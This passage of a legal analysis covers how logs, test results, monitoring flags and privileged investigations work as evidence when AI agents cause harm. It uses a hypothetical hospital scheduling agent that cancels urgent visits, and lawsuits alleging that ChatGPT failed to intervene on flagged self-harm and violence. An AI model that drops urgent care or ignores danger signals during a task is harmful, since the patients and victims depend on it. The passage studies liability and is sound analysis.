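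Even if the new draft took effect, much of the hospital developer's log would fall outside it, because the draft applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An entry showing that the agent sent a cancellation at 2:14 p.m. is a record of an event, not an expert opinion. The draft would matter more if the developer had asked another AI system to read the log and explain why the agent failed, then offered that explanation to the jury in place of an expert's.

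### The English presumption and the Post Office

English civil courts generally admit hearsay and let the judge decide how much weight to give it, so the developer could offer its incident report and the patient's lawyers could attack it as self-serving. English courts also presume that the computer that produced a record was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. A 1984 statute had required the party relying on a computer record in a criminal case to prove that the computer was reliable. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, which left the older presumption about mechanical instruments in place.

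The Post Office cases show how much damage the presumption can do. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions of people who ran local post offices, in cases linked to an accounting system called Horizon. Horizon showed money missing from their branches, but it had bugs that could create false shortfalls. Before a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft in 2010, she repeatedly asked for more records of Horizon's problems but did not get them. To rebut the presumption, a defendant needed the kind of evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built Horizon, could supply.

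Fujitsu's support staff had a Known Error Log of faults and workarounds. When more than 500 branch operators sued the Post Office, it resisted handing over the log, saying the log was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. The claimants eventually obtained thousands of entries. In December 2019, Justice Peter Fraser relied heavily on the log and Fujitsu's other support records to find that bugs had caused errors in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

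An error log is unusually valuable under this presumption because it may be the only evidence that can rebut it. A company that relies on its computer records benefits if no such log exists, or if the other side never finds out about it. Suppose an English heart patient sues, and the agent's log lists a clerk as the person who ordered the calendar cleared. The judge will presume that the entry is right. A note from the developer's engineers that the logging software sometimes confused one user with another could rebut that presumption, and the patient may have no other way to discover the fault.

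In January 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, in criminal cases, that computers work correctly. The ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages. An AI agent's log contains both. The consultation closed that April, and the presumption stayed in force while the ministry considered the responses. In a US court, the developer would have to offer some proof that its system worked, though a short certificate might be enough.

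### What makes a log useful to the defense

A developer that expects to defend itself in a US court will generally find an automatic log more useful than a written report. The log avoids most of the hearsay problem, and it is much less likely to be excluded under *Palmer* because software wrote the entries before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit.

To prove that the clerk gave the order, though, the developer needs a log that identifies each user and separates what users typed from what the model wrote. The log should also include timestamps and the version number and cover every session, since gaps would let the patient argue that a missing entry contained an instruction to protect urgent visits. It also helps if engineers use the same logs for everyday repairs, because they are then likely to notice errors in the logging software.

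The developer should calculate a hash when it saves each log, because a hash calculated months later, when the file is copied for the court, can't show that nobody altered the log in between. An engineer must be able to explain the logging system, and a dated list of its known faults would help the engineer show that none of them affected this session. The patient could obtain the list in discovery and use it to challenge the entry, but without it the engineer would have to ask the jury to trust a system whose failures nobody had tracked.

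## Records as proof that the developer knew of a danger

The 2% test shows how often the agent canceled urgent visits and that the developer had this figure before it released the agent. Lawyers call such knowledge notice. A plaintiff can use some records to prove notice that would be hearsay if used to prove that what they say is true. If a hospital manager emailed the developer that "your agent keeps dropping urgent visits", the patient can offer the email to prove that the developer was warned, without relying on it to prove that the warning was true.

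### Actual and constructive notice

A company has actual notice when it knows of a danger. The law usually treats what employees learn in the course of their jobs as the company's knowledge. If the engineer who ran the full-calendar test saw the 2% result, the developer had actual notice even if no executive heard about it.

A company has constructive notice of a danger when it should have discovered it, either from information it had or from information it would have found with reasonable care. Many of the leading cases are about slippery floors. In *Gordon v. American Museum of Natural History* (1986), a visitor fell on the museum's steps and blamed a piece of waxed paper. New York's highest court ruled for the museum because nothing showed that the paper had been there long enough for staff to find it. A developer that had received complaints about its agent for a month would have a harder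 time arguing that it lacked time to discover the problem.

Monitoring flags don't fit neatly into either category. If no employee read a flag, the plaintiff will probably have to argue that a reasonable company would have read it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts also examine how the AI system itself works. To trace fault back to the people responsible, courts would treat the system's predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. Under that approach, which is not current law, a system that detects danger and alerts nobody could be evidence of careless design.

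### How much knowledge each claim requires

| Claim | What the patient must prove about knowledge | How the 2% test helps |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer knew or should have known of the danger | It proves actual notice |
| Failure to warn | Usually the same, though some states ask whether anyone could have known | It shows what the developer could have told the hospital |
| Defective design | Often only that the danger was foreseeable, and in some states nothing | It shows the fault, whoever knew about it |
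| Punitive damages | Usually that the developer consciously disregarded the danger | It helps if someone with authority saw the result and ignored it |

Actual notice matters most for punitive damages. In California, the patient would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". To get punitive damages from a company there, the patient must also link the misconduct to an officer, a director or a "managing agent", meaning someone with real authority over company policy. The engineer's knowledge would be enough for negligence but probably not for punitive damages.

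In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A patient awarded $1 million in compensation could still seek several million more in punitive damages.

### What the developer did with the test result

The jury's view of the 2% result depends on the records of what happened next. Suppose the team added a rule that a nurse must approve urgent cancellations, then ran the test again and found a failure rate of 0.1%. The file would then be good evidence of care. If a manager instead replied "ship it anyway", the same 2% result would help prove recklessness. A developer that fixed the problem but kept only the first test would have a hard time proving that it had fixed it.

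Ford's experience with the Pinto, a small car from the 1970s, is the standard warning. The company's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could leak in a rear collision, and the possible fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was badly burned. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, which an appeals court upheld in 1981.

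A jury's reaction is harder to predict when a developer considered a fix and rejected it for a defensible reason. The team might have written that the fix would require nurses to approve hundreds of changes a day, and that the delay would harm more patients than the fault. The Learned Hand formula uses this kind of comparison, but jurors may dislike seeing it in writing.

### Viscusi's experiment on cost-benefit analysis

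The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), with nearly 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about a carmaker whose faulty electrical design caused fires that killed four people a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year, or $4 million for each life saved. In some versions, the company had done no formal analysis. In others, it had compared the cost with a dollar value for the lives at stake and decided against the change.

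Participants punished the company more heavily when it had done the analysis. When the company used a higher value for each life, participants gave larger awards, probably because they took that figure as a starting point for their own.

The experiment is clearly limited because participants read a short summary and didn't hear witnesses, deliberate as a jury or face a judge who could reduce the award. A 2002 book on mock-jury research included the study, and the Supreme Court declined to rely on that research in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) because Exxon had partly funded the research.

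The study applies best to an AI developer's launch memo that weighs injuries against cost or lost users. It is much less relevant to an ordinary test result, since the 2% figure doesn't assign a monetary value to life. The company in Viscusi's study also didn't make the car safer after its analysis, so the study can't show how jurors would treat a developer that found a fault and fixed it.

### The flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

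Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their original *Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The parents also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

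According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review. They say it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

If the numbers are right, they are good evidence of constructive notice, because even a company that reviewed only messages above 90% confidence would have had 23 to review from one teenager. The numbers are weaker evidence of actual notice unless someone at OpenAI read them.

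The parents' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) therefore also relies on people's decisions. It alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it never to "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then allegedly grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. For punitive damages, records of who approved those changes and what they knew about the risks could matter more than all 377 flags.

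OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards, and that he had shown signs of serious risk before he used ChatGPT. It also cited its testing of the model before release. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026, so the flag counts and the claims about executives' knowledge remain allegations.

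### The banned account in the Tumbler Ridge cases

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that its automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered whether to refer it to law enforcement. The company banned the account for violating its usage policy but did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The shooter later opened a second account.

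The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's staff knew more than this. According to Michigan Public (2026), one of the suits filed on April 29 alleges that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but the managers only deactivated the account. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes an allegation that two of the employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm. OPB (2026) covers a later group of suits, whose central accusation is that OpenAI executives put image ahead of safety. Accusations about executives could be particularly important for punitive damages if California law applies.

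The Tumbler Ridge cases differ from *Raine* because OpenAI agrees that people reviewed the account. It therefore can't plausibly say that it had never heard of the user, though it can in some other cases. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for example, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The factual dispute in the Tumbler Ridge cases is over how serious the danger looked to the reviewers in June 2025, and their notes and messages are probably the best evidence of that.

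Even conclusive proof that a developer knew of a danger may not be enough to make it liable. US law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, even if they foresee it. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) created an exception for psychotherapists whose patients threaten others. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users. McIntyre reports that OpenAI answered in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The company asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits and argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots.

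OpenAI has used the chat logs in its own defense. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the safeguards worked much of the time. The plaintiffs could reply that 1,800 refusals should have led someone to look at the account again, especially if many of them came after the ban.

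After the shooting, OpenAI lowered its threshold for contacting the police. It said it would have reported the account under the new threshold, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Rule 407 should stop the plaintiffs from using this change to prove negligence, but they may be able to use it to show that a lower threshold was feasible if OpenAI disputes that.

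No court has decided whether OpenAI was negligent. In September 2026, the company asked the federal court in California to dismiss the suits and send the cases to British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The request was still pending in early December. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep all of the shooter's chat logs sealed from the public (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

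### Jurors and a warning that somebody overruled

A 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* offers some evidence on how jurors treat ignored flags. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They randomly assigned participants to versions in which the radiologist used no AI, the AI also missed the problem, or the AI flagged it. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

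| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged the problem | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist noticeably more harshly when the radiologist had rejected an AI's flag. When the AI had agreed with the radiologist, participants were only slightly more lenient than when no AI was used, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

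Among participants who also read that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. It fell much less in the lung-cancer case.

The closest AI equivalent to the study's radiologist is a human reviewer who reads a flag and decides not to act, as OpenAI's staff allegedly did in the Tumbler Ridge cases. The study is less useful for *Raine*, where the parents complain that the flags led to no intervention. A radiologist also examines one patient at a time and owes that patient a duty of care, while a developer may have millions of flags and may owe no such duty to a user's victim. The study's participants also judged written scenarios online, without deliberating.

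The result about false alarms probably matters more for developers than for radiologists, because very few users are planning violence. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million users are planning violence, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 dangerous users and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A developer that wants to explain this to a jury needs records of how many flags its reviewers checked and how many of those were false.

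### Can one email make a company careful?

In *The 6D effect* (2023), AI researcher Stephen Casper argues that a single documented warning can make a company much more cautious. The name stands for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Once an employee has put a risk in writing, the company knows that a plaintiff may find the message in discovery and use it to prove that the company was aware of the risk. Casper advises employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and wants AI companies to adopt policies that require it.

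In the hospital case, suppose that fixing the agent costs $300,000 and that, without a written warning, the developer expects a 20% chance of having to pay $1 million. Its expected loss is $200,000, so it has no financial reason to fix the fault. An engineer then emails a manager about the 2% result. If the email raises the chance of having to pay to 40%, and punitive damages raise the amount to $2 million, the expected loss becomes $800,000, which is more than the fix costs.

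Casper's historical examples are less convincing. They include the Ford Pinto, the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, and a suit against 3M and other makers of long-lasting industrial chemicals. By Casper's account, the company in each case received warnings and went ahead anyway, so these are better examples of liability after a disaster than of caution beforehand. The Grenfell claims ended in a settlement, which isn't a finding of fault. Casper writes that *Hardwick v. 3M* led to a ruling against the company, but the 2022 ruling only allowed a class action to proceed, and an appeals court ordered the case dismissed in November 2023.

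A written warning may also lead to a fix that mainly protects the company. The developer could require a nurse to approve every calendar change, even a rescheduled dental cleaning. This would look careful in court, but nurses with hundreds of requests a day might start approving them without reading them. Even an engineer's email about a tiny risk could lead to such a fix, because the company would not want to explain to a jury why a cheap precaution wasn't worth taking.

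The other risk, which Casper acknowledges, is that companies respond by keeping such warnings out of writing. A manager can ask the engineer to call next time instead of writing. The developer still has actual notice after a phone call, and the engineer can testify about it. But the manager may remember the call differently, and an email written before the accident is usually more persuasive than a memory of a conversation from two years earlier. An instruction to avoid writing about risks could also look very bad for the company if the patient's lawyers found it.

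Casper's mechanism is therefore most likely to work when a fix is affordable, the warning is specific, and the company can't easily prevent people from writing it down. None of the examples measures how often that happens.

### When the developer should have looked

Not running the full-calendar test wouldn't protect the hospital's developer from a negligence claim if a reasonable developer would have run it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. In California, strict liability for failure to warn similarly covers risks that were "knowable" from the best scientific knowledge available at the time, even if the manufacturer didn't know about them.

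In practice, though, ignorance still helps the developer. The patient would have to show that a careful developer would have thought to test the agent with a full calendar and that the test would have revealed the fault. An expert with access to the same version of the agent might show this. Otherwise the patient would have to rely on complaints from other hospitals, published research or what competitors tested.

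Ignorance is a much better defense against punitive damages, because a company can't consciously disregard a danger it has never considered. That gives developers a reason to avoid some tests. But a developer takes a risk if it suspects a problem and deliberately avoids confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Another court might apply similar reasoning to a manager who canceled the full-calendar test after an engineer predicted that the agent would fail.

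A developer also can't control what other people report to it. In another suit against OpenAI, a woman identified as Doe says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges that OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict the man's account. If that is true, she could use OpenAI's reply to prove actual notice, even if its monitoring had flagged none of the man's messages.

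## Legal privilege and safety work directed by lawyers

An engineer's email about the 2% test can help prove that the developer knew of the danger. Two legal protections can allow the developer to withhold some documents of this kind from an opponent, and both usually depend on lawyers being involved. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party, its lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. A developer that wants to keep its account of a failure confidential therefore has a reason to put lawyers in charge of the investigation.

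### What each protection covers

If a manager asks the company's lawyer whether the canceled cardiology appointment could make the developer liable, privilege covers the question and the answer. It can also cover communications with a technical consultant whose help the lawyer needs to give the advice. Copying a lawyer on an ordinary engineering email doesn't make it privileged. Work-product protection would cover the lawyer's notes from interviewing the engineers after the patient threatened to sue.

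| | Attorney-client privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company expect a lawsuit? | No | Yes |
| What if it shares the material with an outsider? | It usually loses the protection | It usually loses the protection only if the outsider is an opponent or likely to pass the material to one |
| Can an opponent get it by showing a need for it? | No | Sometimes, if the opponent has a substantial need and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship |

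Courts give lawyers' own opinions and strategy stronger protection than other work product. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports that courts disagree about whether a company that shows a protected document to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs. A developer that wants to cooperate with a safety regulator may therefore prefer to explain a failure by phone.

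The party claiming either protection has to justify it, normally by listing the withheld documents in a privilege log. Some companies withhold too much at first. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* that plaintiffs in the litigation over social media's effects on teenagers complained that Meta had removed more than 73,000 documents from its privilege logs and produced them months after fact discovery closed.

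Using a chatbot instead of a lawyer may forfeit both protections. In *United States v. Heppner*, a former executive facing fraud charges discussed the case with a publicly available AI tool. Inside Privacy's *AI and Legal Privilege* explains that the court found neither protection applied, because no lawyer was involved in the exchanges and the tool wasn't confidential.

### Why the facts remain discoverable

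In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what a drug company's employees had told its lawyers during an internal investigation, but held that employees can't refuse to reveal a fact just because they have told a lawyer about it. The heart patient's lawyers therefore can't ask an engineer what he or she told the company's lawyer about the calendar, but they can ask whether the agent ignored the word "urgent".

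Existing records don't become privileged when someone sends them to a lawyer, so the activity log remains discoverable. A patient who has the log will find it harder to argue that they also need the developer's analysis of it. If the log has expired and a consultant's notes contain the only description of the session, the patient has a much better argument for getting the factual parts of those notes. Keeping good logs can therefore help a developer protect its analysis.

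The patient may still struggle to explain the failure from the log alone. The patient's expert would have to repeat work the developer's consultant has already done, probably with less money and less knowledge of the system.

### Investigations that serve two purposes

A company usually has to find out why its system failed, even if nobody sues. When lawyers direct that work, a judge must decide whether its purpose was legal advice, preparation for a lawsuit or ordinary business. Much of the recent case law on this question concerns data breaches.

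In 2019 a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate at the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report described the attack, the failed security controls and the steps the bank should take next.

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on its 2019 data breach by the security firm Mandiant. The bank hadn't shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report, or none, without the prospect of a lawsuit. It already had a contract with Mandiant for nearly identical services, and first paid for the work from a "business critical" budget. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm,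 according to Baker McKenzie.

The law firm Clark Hill lost a similar dispute in 2021, even though it had shared its report less widely. A hacker had broken into its systems and published the asylum application of a client, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, who then sued. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, an ordinary one by its usual security vendor and another by a consultant hired by its outside lawyers to help them prepare for litigation. The judge found that there had been only one, because the usual vendor had apparently produced no findings and Clark Hill's whole understanding of the attack came from its lawyers and their consultant (Peretti, Knight and Poole, 2021, *Potential Solutions for Maintaining Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protections*).

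The consultant's report also contained pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had given it to IT staff and the FBI. The judge concluded that the firm wanted expertise in cybersecurity rather than legal advice, so neither protection applied.

After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another for its lawyers, and the court protected the work done for the lawyers. Target had needed a separate investigation anyway to satisfy the payment card companies. Baker McKenzie recommends running two investigations, but none of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed did so mainly to protect privilege, because they thought it was expensive and unnecessary.

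Courts also apply different tests. For work product, many ask whether the company would have prepared a substantially similar document without the prospect of a lawsuit. For privilege, many require legal advice to be the main purpose. The D.C. Circuit applied a looser privilege test in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014), which involved a defense contractor's internal investigation of alleged fraud. The trial judge had ordered the contractor to produce the results because regulations and company policy required the investigation anyway. The appeals court held that privilege applied as long as legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. Clark Hill relied on that decision, but the judge in its case didn't address the test directly.

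Testing before an incident is much harder to protect. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from the two years before its 2015 breach. The court ordered Premera to produce them because the audits were normal business functions, even though lawyers had supervised them. The hospital developer's 2% test would probably be discoverable for the same reason.

In England, the House of Lords reached a similar result in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979). The railway had investigated a fatal collision partly to improve safety and partly to prepare for a claim. The court ordered it to give the accident report to the victim's widow because preparing for litigation was not the report's dominant purpose. In EU competition investigations, privilege doesn't cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers.

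### Lawyers who ask for no report

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 to find out how these rules affect investigations. They spoke with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with data breaches.

All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage the security company to write a final report, and about half normally told it not to. One estimated that about 75% of their cases produced a written report before the Capital One decision, and no more than 25% did afterwards. An investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer said "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" This works even if a judge would have rejected the claim of privilege, because there is no report to hand over.

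Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company had good security or was unlikely to be sued. Several avoided asking for one when the investigation found serious failings. As a result, companies with serious failings could be the least likely to get a written explanation of them.

Several lawyers also made sure recommendations were not written down. If a company followed only three of nine suggestions and then suffered another breach, a plaintiff could use the other six to argue that it had been careless. General security advice could also make the investigation look like ordinary business, as it did for Clark Hill. Many lawyers thought explaining the recommendations aloud was enough, but investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses a company needed to block or allow. Investigators also said that IT staff found it harder to get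 money for improvements without a written recommendation to show their managers.

Most lawyers restricted important discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Employees who knew the technical systems best often had to leave a call after answering questions. Insurers almost never received the final report. One regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because companies usually didn't have them.

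Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't establish how common these practices are or prove that the Capital One decision caused them. They found interviewees through insurers' lists of approved law firms, lists of prominent practices and recommendations from other interviewees. They didn't interview companies' own general counsel. They took notes instead of recording because recording made people uncomfortable, but they sent participants a summary to correct.

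The evidence that lawyers discourage reports is fairly strong, because lawyers described their own behavior and investigators and regulators described its effects. There is weaker evidence that this makes companies less secure, because the study didn't compare later breaches at companies with and without reports, and investigators have a financial interest in selling written advice and follow-up work.

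The interviews also provide little evidence that companies avoid testing. Privilege rarely covers security tests done before a breach, but most interviewees thought the benefits of testing easily outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers did soften alarming language, and one told a security company to leave a damaging assessment as a draft.

### Protecting the analysis but disclosing the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for a company's response to a cyberattack. It would protect internal technical discussions and consultants' reports, whether or not a lawyer was involved. The company could share this material with insurers, regulators and business partners without losing protection. Tests done before the attack would remain discoverable. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest a rule like Rule 407, the federal rule on repairs, to limit how plaintiffs could use the response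 at trial.

In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts, including when the attack happened, the systems the attacker reached, the weaknesses the attacker used and the defenses in place. A 2022 federal law already requires operators of critical infrastructure to report such details to the government, and the proposal would extend that requirement to other severe attacks. A more ambitious version would require companies to preserve server logs, files and disk images through a separate process and give them to plaintiffs in discovery.

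If a similar law covered AI failures, the heart patient would get the log but not the engineers' explanation of it. The engineers could then write that explanation freely and share it with colleagues. Confidential reporting systems in aviation and medicine are based on the same idea.

The main objection to the proposed privilege is that plaintiffs would lose some of their most useful evidence. Capital One's customers obtained Mandiant's report under the existing rules, but the privilege would have protected it. Raw logs are a poor substitute for such a report when a plaintiff can't afford an expert to interpret them. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest requiring software that partly automates turning raw evidence into reports, but a tool that can reconstruct an email break-in may not be able to explain why an AI agent misunderstood a calendar.

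Companies would also have some control over which facts they disclosed. If a company collected and selected the evidence itself, anything it didn't collect would be lost, which is why the ambitious version requires separate preservation. The term "incident" would also need a definition. A break-in is usually easy to identify, but an agent might occasionally cancel the wrong appointment for months, and the developer could label ordinary quality reviews as incident response to keep them confidential.

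The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, has suggested a cybersecurity privilege that courts could override when an opponent has a substantial need for the material. That would be fairer to plaintiffs, but companies would again be unable to predict whether a court would order them to produce a report. The reform that Schwarcz and colleagues propose also needs both of its parts. If lawmakers adopted the privilege without the disclosure, plaintiffs would be worse off than they are now.

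### Meta's research on teenagers

The crime-fraud exception removes privilege from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Courts disagree about whether it also covers other deliberate wrongdoing, according to McGuireWoods' *Court Rules That Crime-Fraud Exception Strips Firm’s Privilege Claim* (2025).

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had broken consumer protection law. The privilege dispute concerned four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed its lawyers' advice about research on teenagers. Meta had produced the documents and then demanded them back. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related federal lawsuits.

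The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, which Judge Yvonne Williams issued on October 23, 2025, describes four documents about the lawyers' advice. According to two of them, lawyers had told researchers to remove findings about what Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those findings. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content.

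Judge Williams rejected the argument that Meta had given up its privilege by speaking publicly about its research. But she applied the crime-fraud exception because she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to "obfuscate its potential liability". She didn't decide whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

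Business groups objected that lawyers routinely advise companies on how to reduce their legal risk. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who warns employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion. That advice might make a lawsuit against the company harder to win, but it could also make the document more accurate. The objection to the word "obfuscate" is reasonable, although advice to remove a research finding is harder to defend than advice to correct an overstatement.

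Williams refused to reconsider on January 5, 2026. Within two weeks, two California courts had declined to apply the exception to the same documents. The federal court considered sworn statements from Meta's employees and found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state court held that advice about the direction of future research, or whether to publish it, remains privileged as long as the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

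Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to order Williams to withdraw her decisions. The court refused on July 16, 2026, because it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Because that standard is so demanding, the refusal left her decisions in place but did not amount to full approval of them. The District joined a multistate settlement with Meta that August, according to Gathright's *D.C. Could Receive Up to $130 Million From Meta* (2026), so a further appeal is unlikely.

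In May 2026, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck, but let it withhold employees' communications with the lawyers who had urged changes. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that state attorneys general had tried repeatedly to get those messages. The ruling allowed plaintiffs to compare versions of the slides without reading the legal advice.

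That solution works only if an original exists. If a lawyer persuades an AI developer not to run a safety test, there is no original to produce, and the advice would usually be privileged under the California state court's reasoning. The D.C. ruling gives plaintiffs an argument for obtaining such advice, especially when the developer already faces a lawsuit, but other courts don't have to follow it.

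### When lawyers commission the hospital report

Suppose the patient's lawyer writes to the hospital developer on day 45. The developer's lawyers hire an outside consultant, tell the engineer to stop working on the draft incident report, and ask the consultant to report only to them.

| Material | Can the patient obtain it? |
|---|---|
| The lawyers' advice about liability | No, unless an exception applies |
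| The lawyers' notes from interviewing engineers | Rarely, but the engineers must answer questions about the facts |
| The consultant's report | Possibly, especially if it is the company's only full account of the failure |
| The engineer's original draft | Yes, because the engineer started it for ordinary business reasons |
| The 2% test, monitoring flags and any surviving activity log | Yes |
| The new rule that a nurse must approve urgent cancellations | Yes, though Rule 407 limits its use at trial |

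The developer can't safely tell the jury that an independent investigation cleared the agent while withholding the consultant's report. A judge would probably treat that statement as giving up the report's legal protection, or prevent the developer from mentioning the investigation.

Claiming work product can also make it harder for a developer to defend deleting logs. Suppose the lawyers had hired the consultant on day 12, after the hospital's complaint, and later claimed that they had expected a lawsuit by then. The developer would struggle to argue that it had no duty to preserve the log on day 30, when its system deleted it.

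To strengthen their claim, the lawyers might show the findings only to the general counsel and two executives. The engineers who built the scheduling feature would answer the consultant's questions but never learn the conclusion. The testing team wouldn't find out which situations it had missed, and neither would engineers working on other agents that use the same calendar software. The hospital's IT staff wouldn't see the findings either.

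An engineer would still have to fix the agent, but might be told to add a nurse's approval without being told that the agent treats a full calendar as a reason to delete appointments. The approval step could protect cardiology patients while the developer's agent for scheduling operating rooms kept the same fault. The developer could avoid this by letting its engineers finish and share their own report while the consultant worked separately for the lawyers, but the patient could then obtain the engineers' report in discovery.

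## The argument that liability discourages recording

Once the patient's lawyer has written, the hospital developer has legal reasons to limit how much of its findings anyone writes down. Several scholars argue that the threat of lawsuits has a similar effect much earlier, when a company decides what to test, log or investigate in the first place. The argument has five premises:

1. People who sue the company can obtain the record.
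2. The record adds more to the company's expected legal costs than it takes away.
3. The company faces little or no penalty for not making the record.
4. The company can do its work without the record.
5. Managers act on these incentives.

If all five are true of a particular record, a company that wants to limit its costs has a reason not to make it. They could all be true of an engineer's candid memo but not of an activity log, so the argument may be right about only some records.

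### Most records never reach a plaintiff

Discovery reaches a record only after somebody sues, and a record that nobody requests adds nothing to the developer's legal costs. People harmed by an AI system may never learn that it was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of a victim whose attacker used generative AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it.

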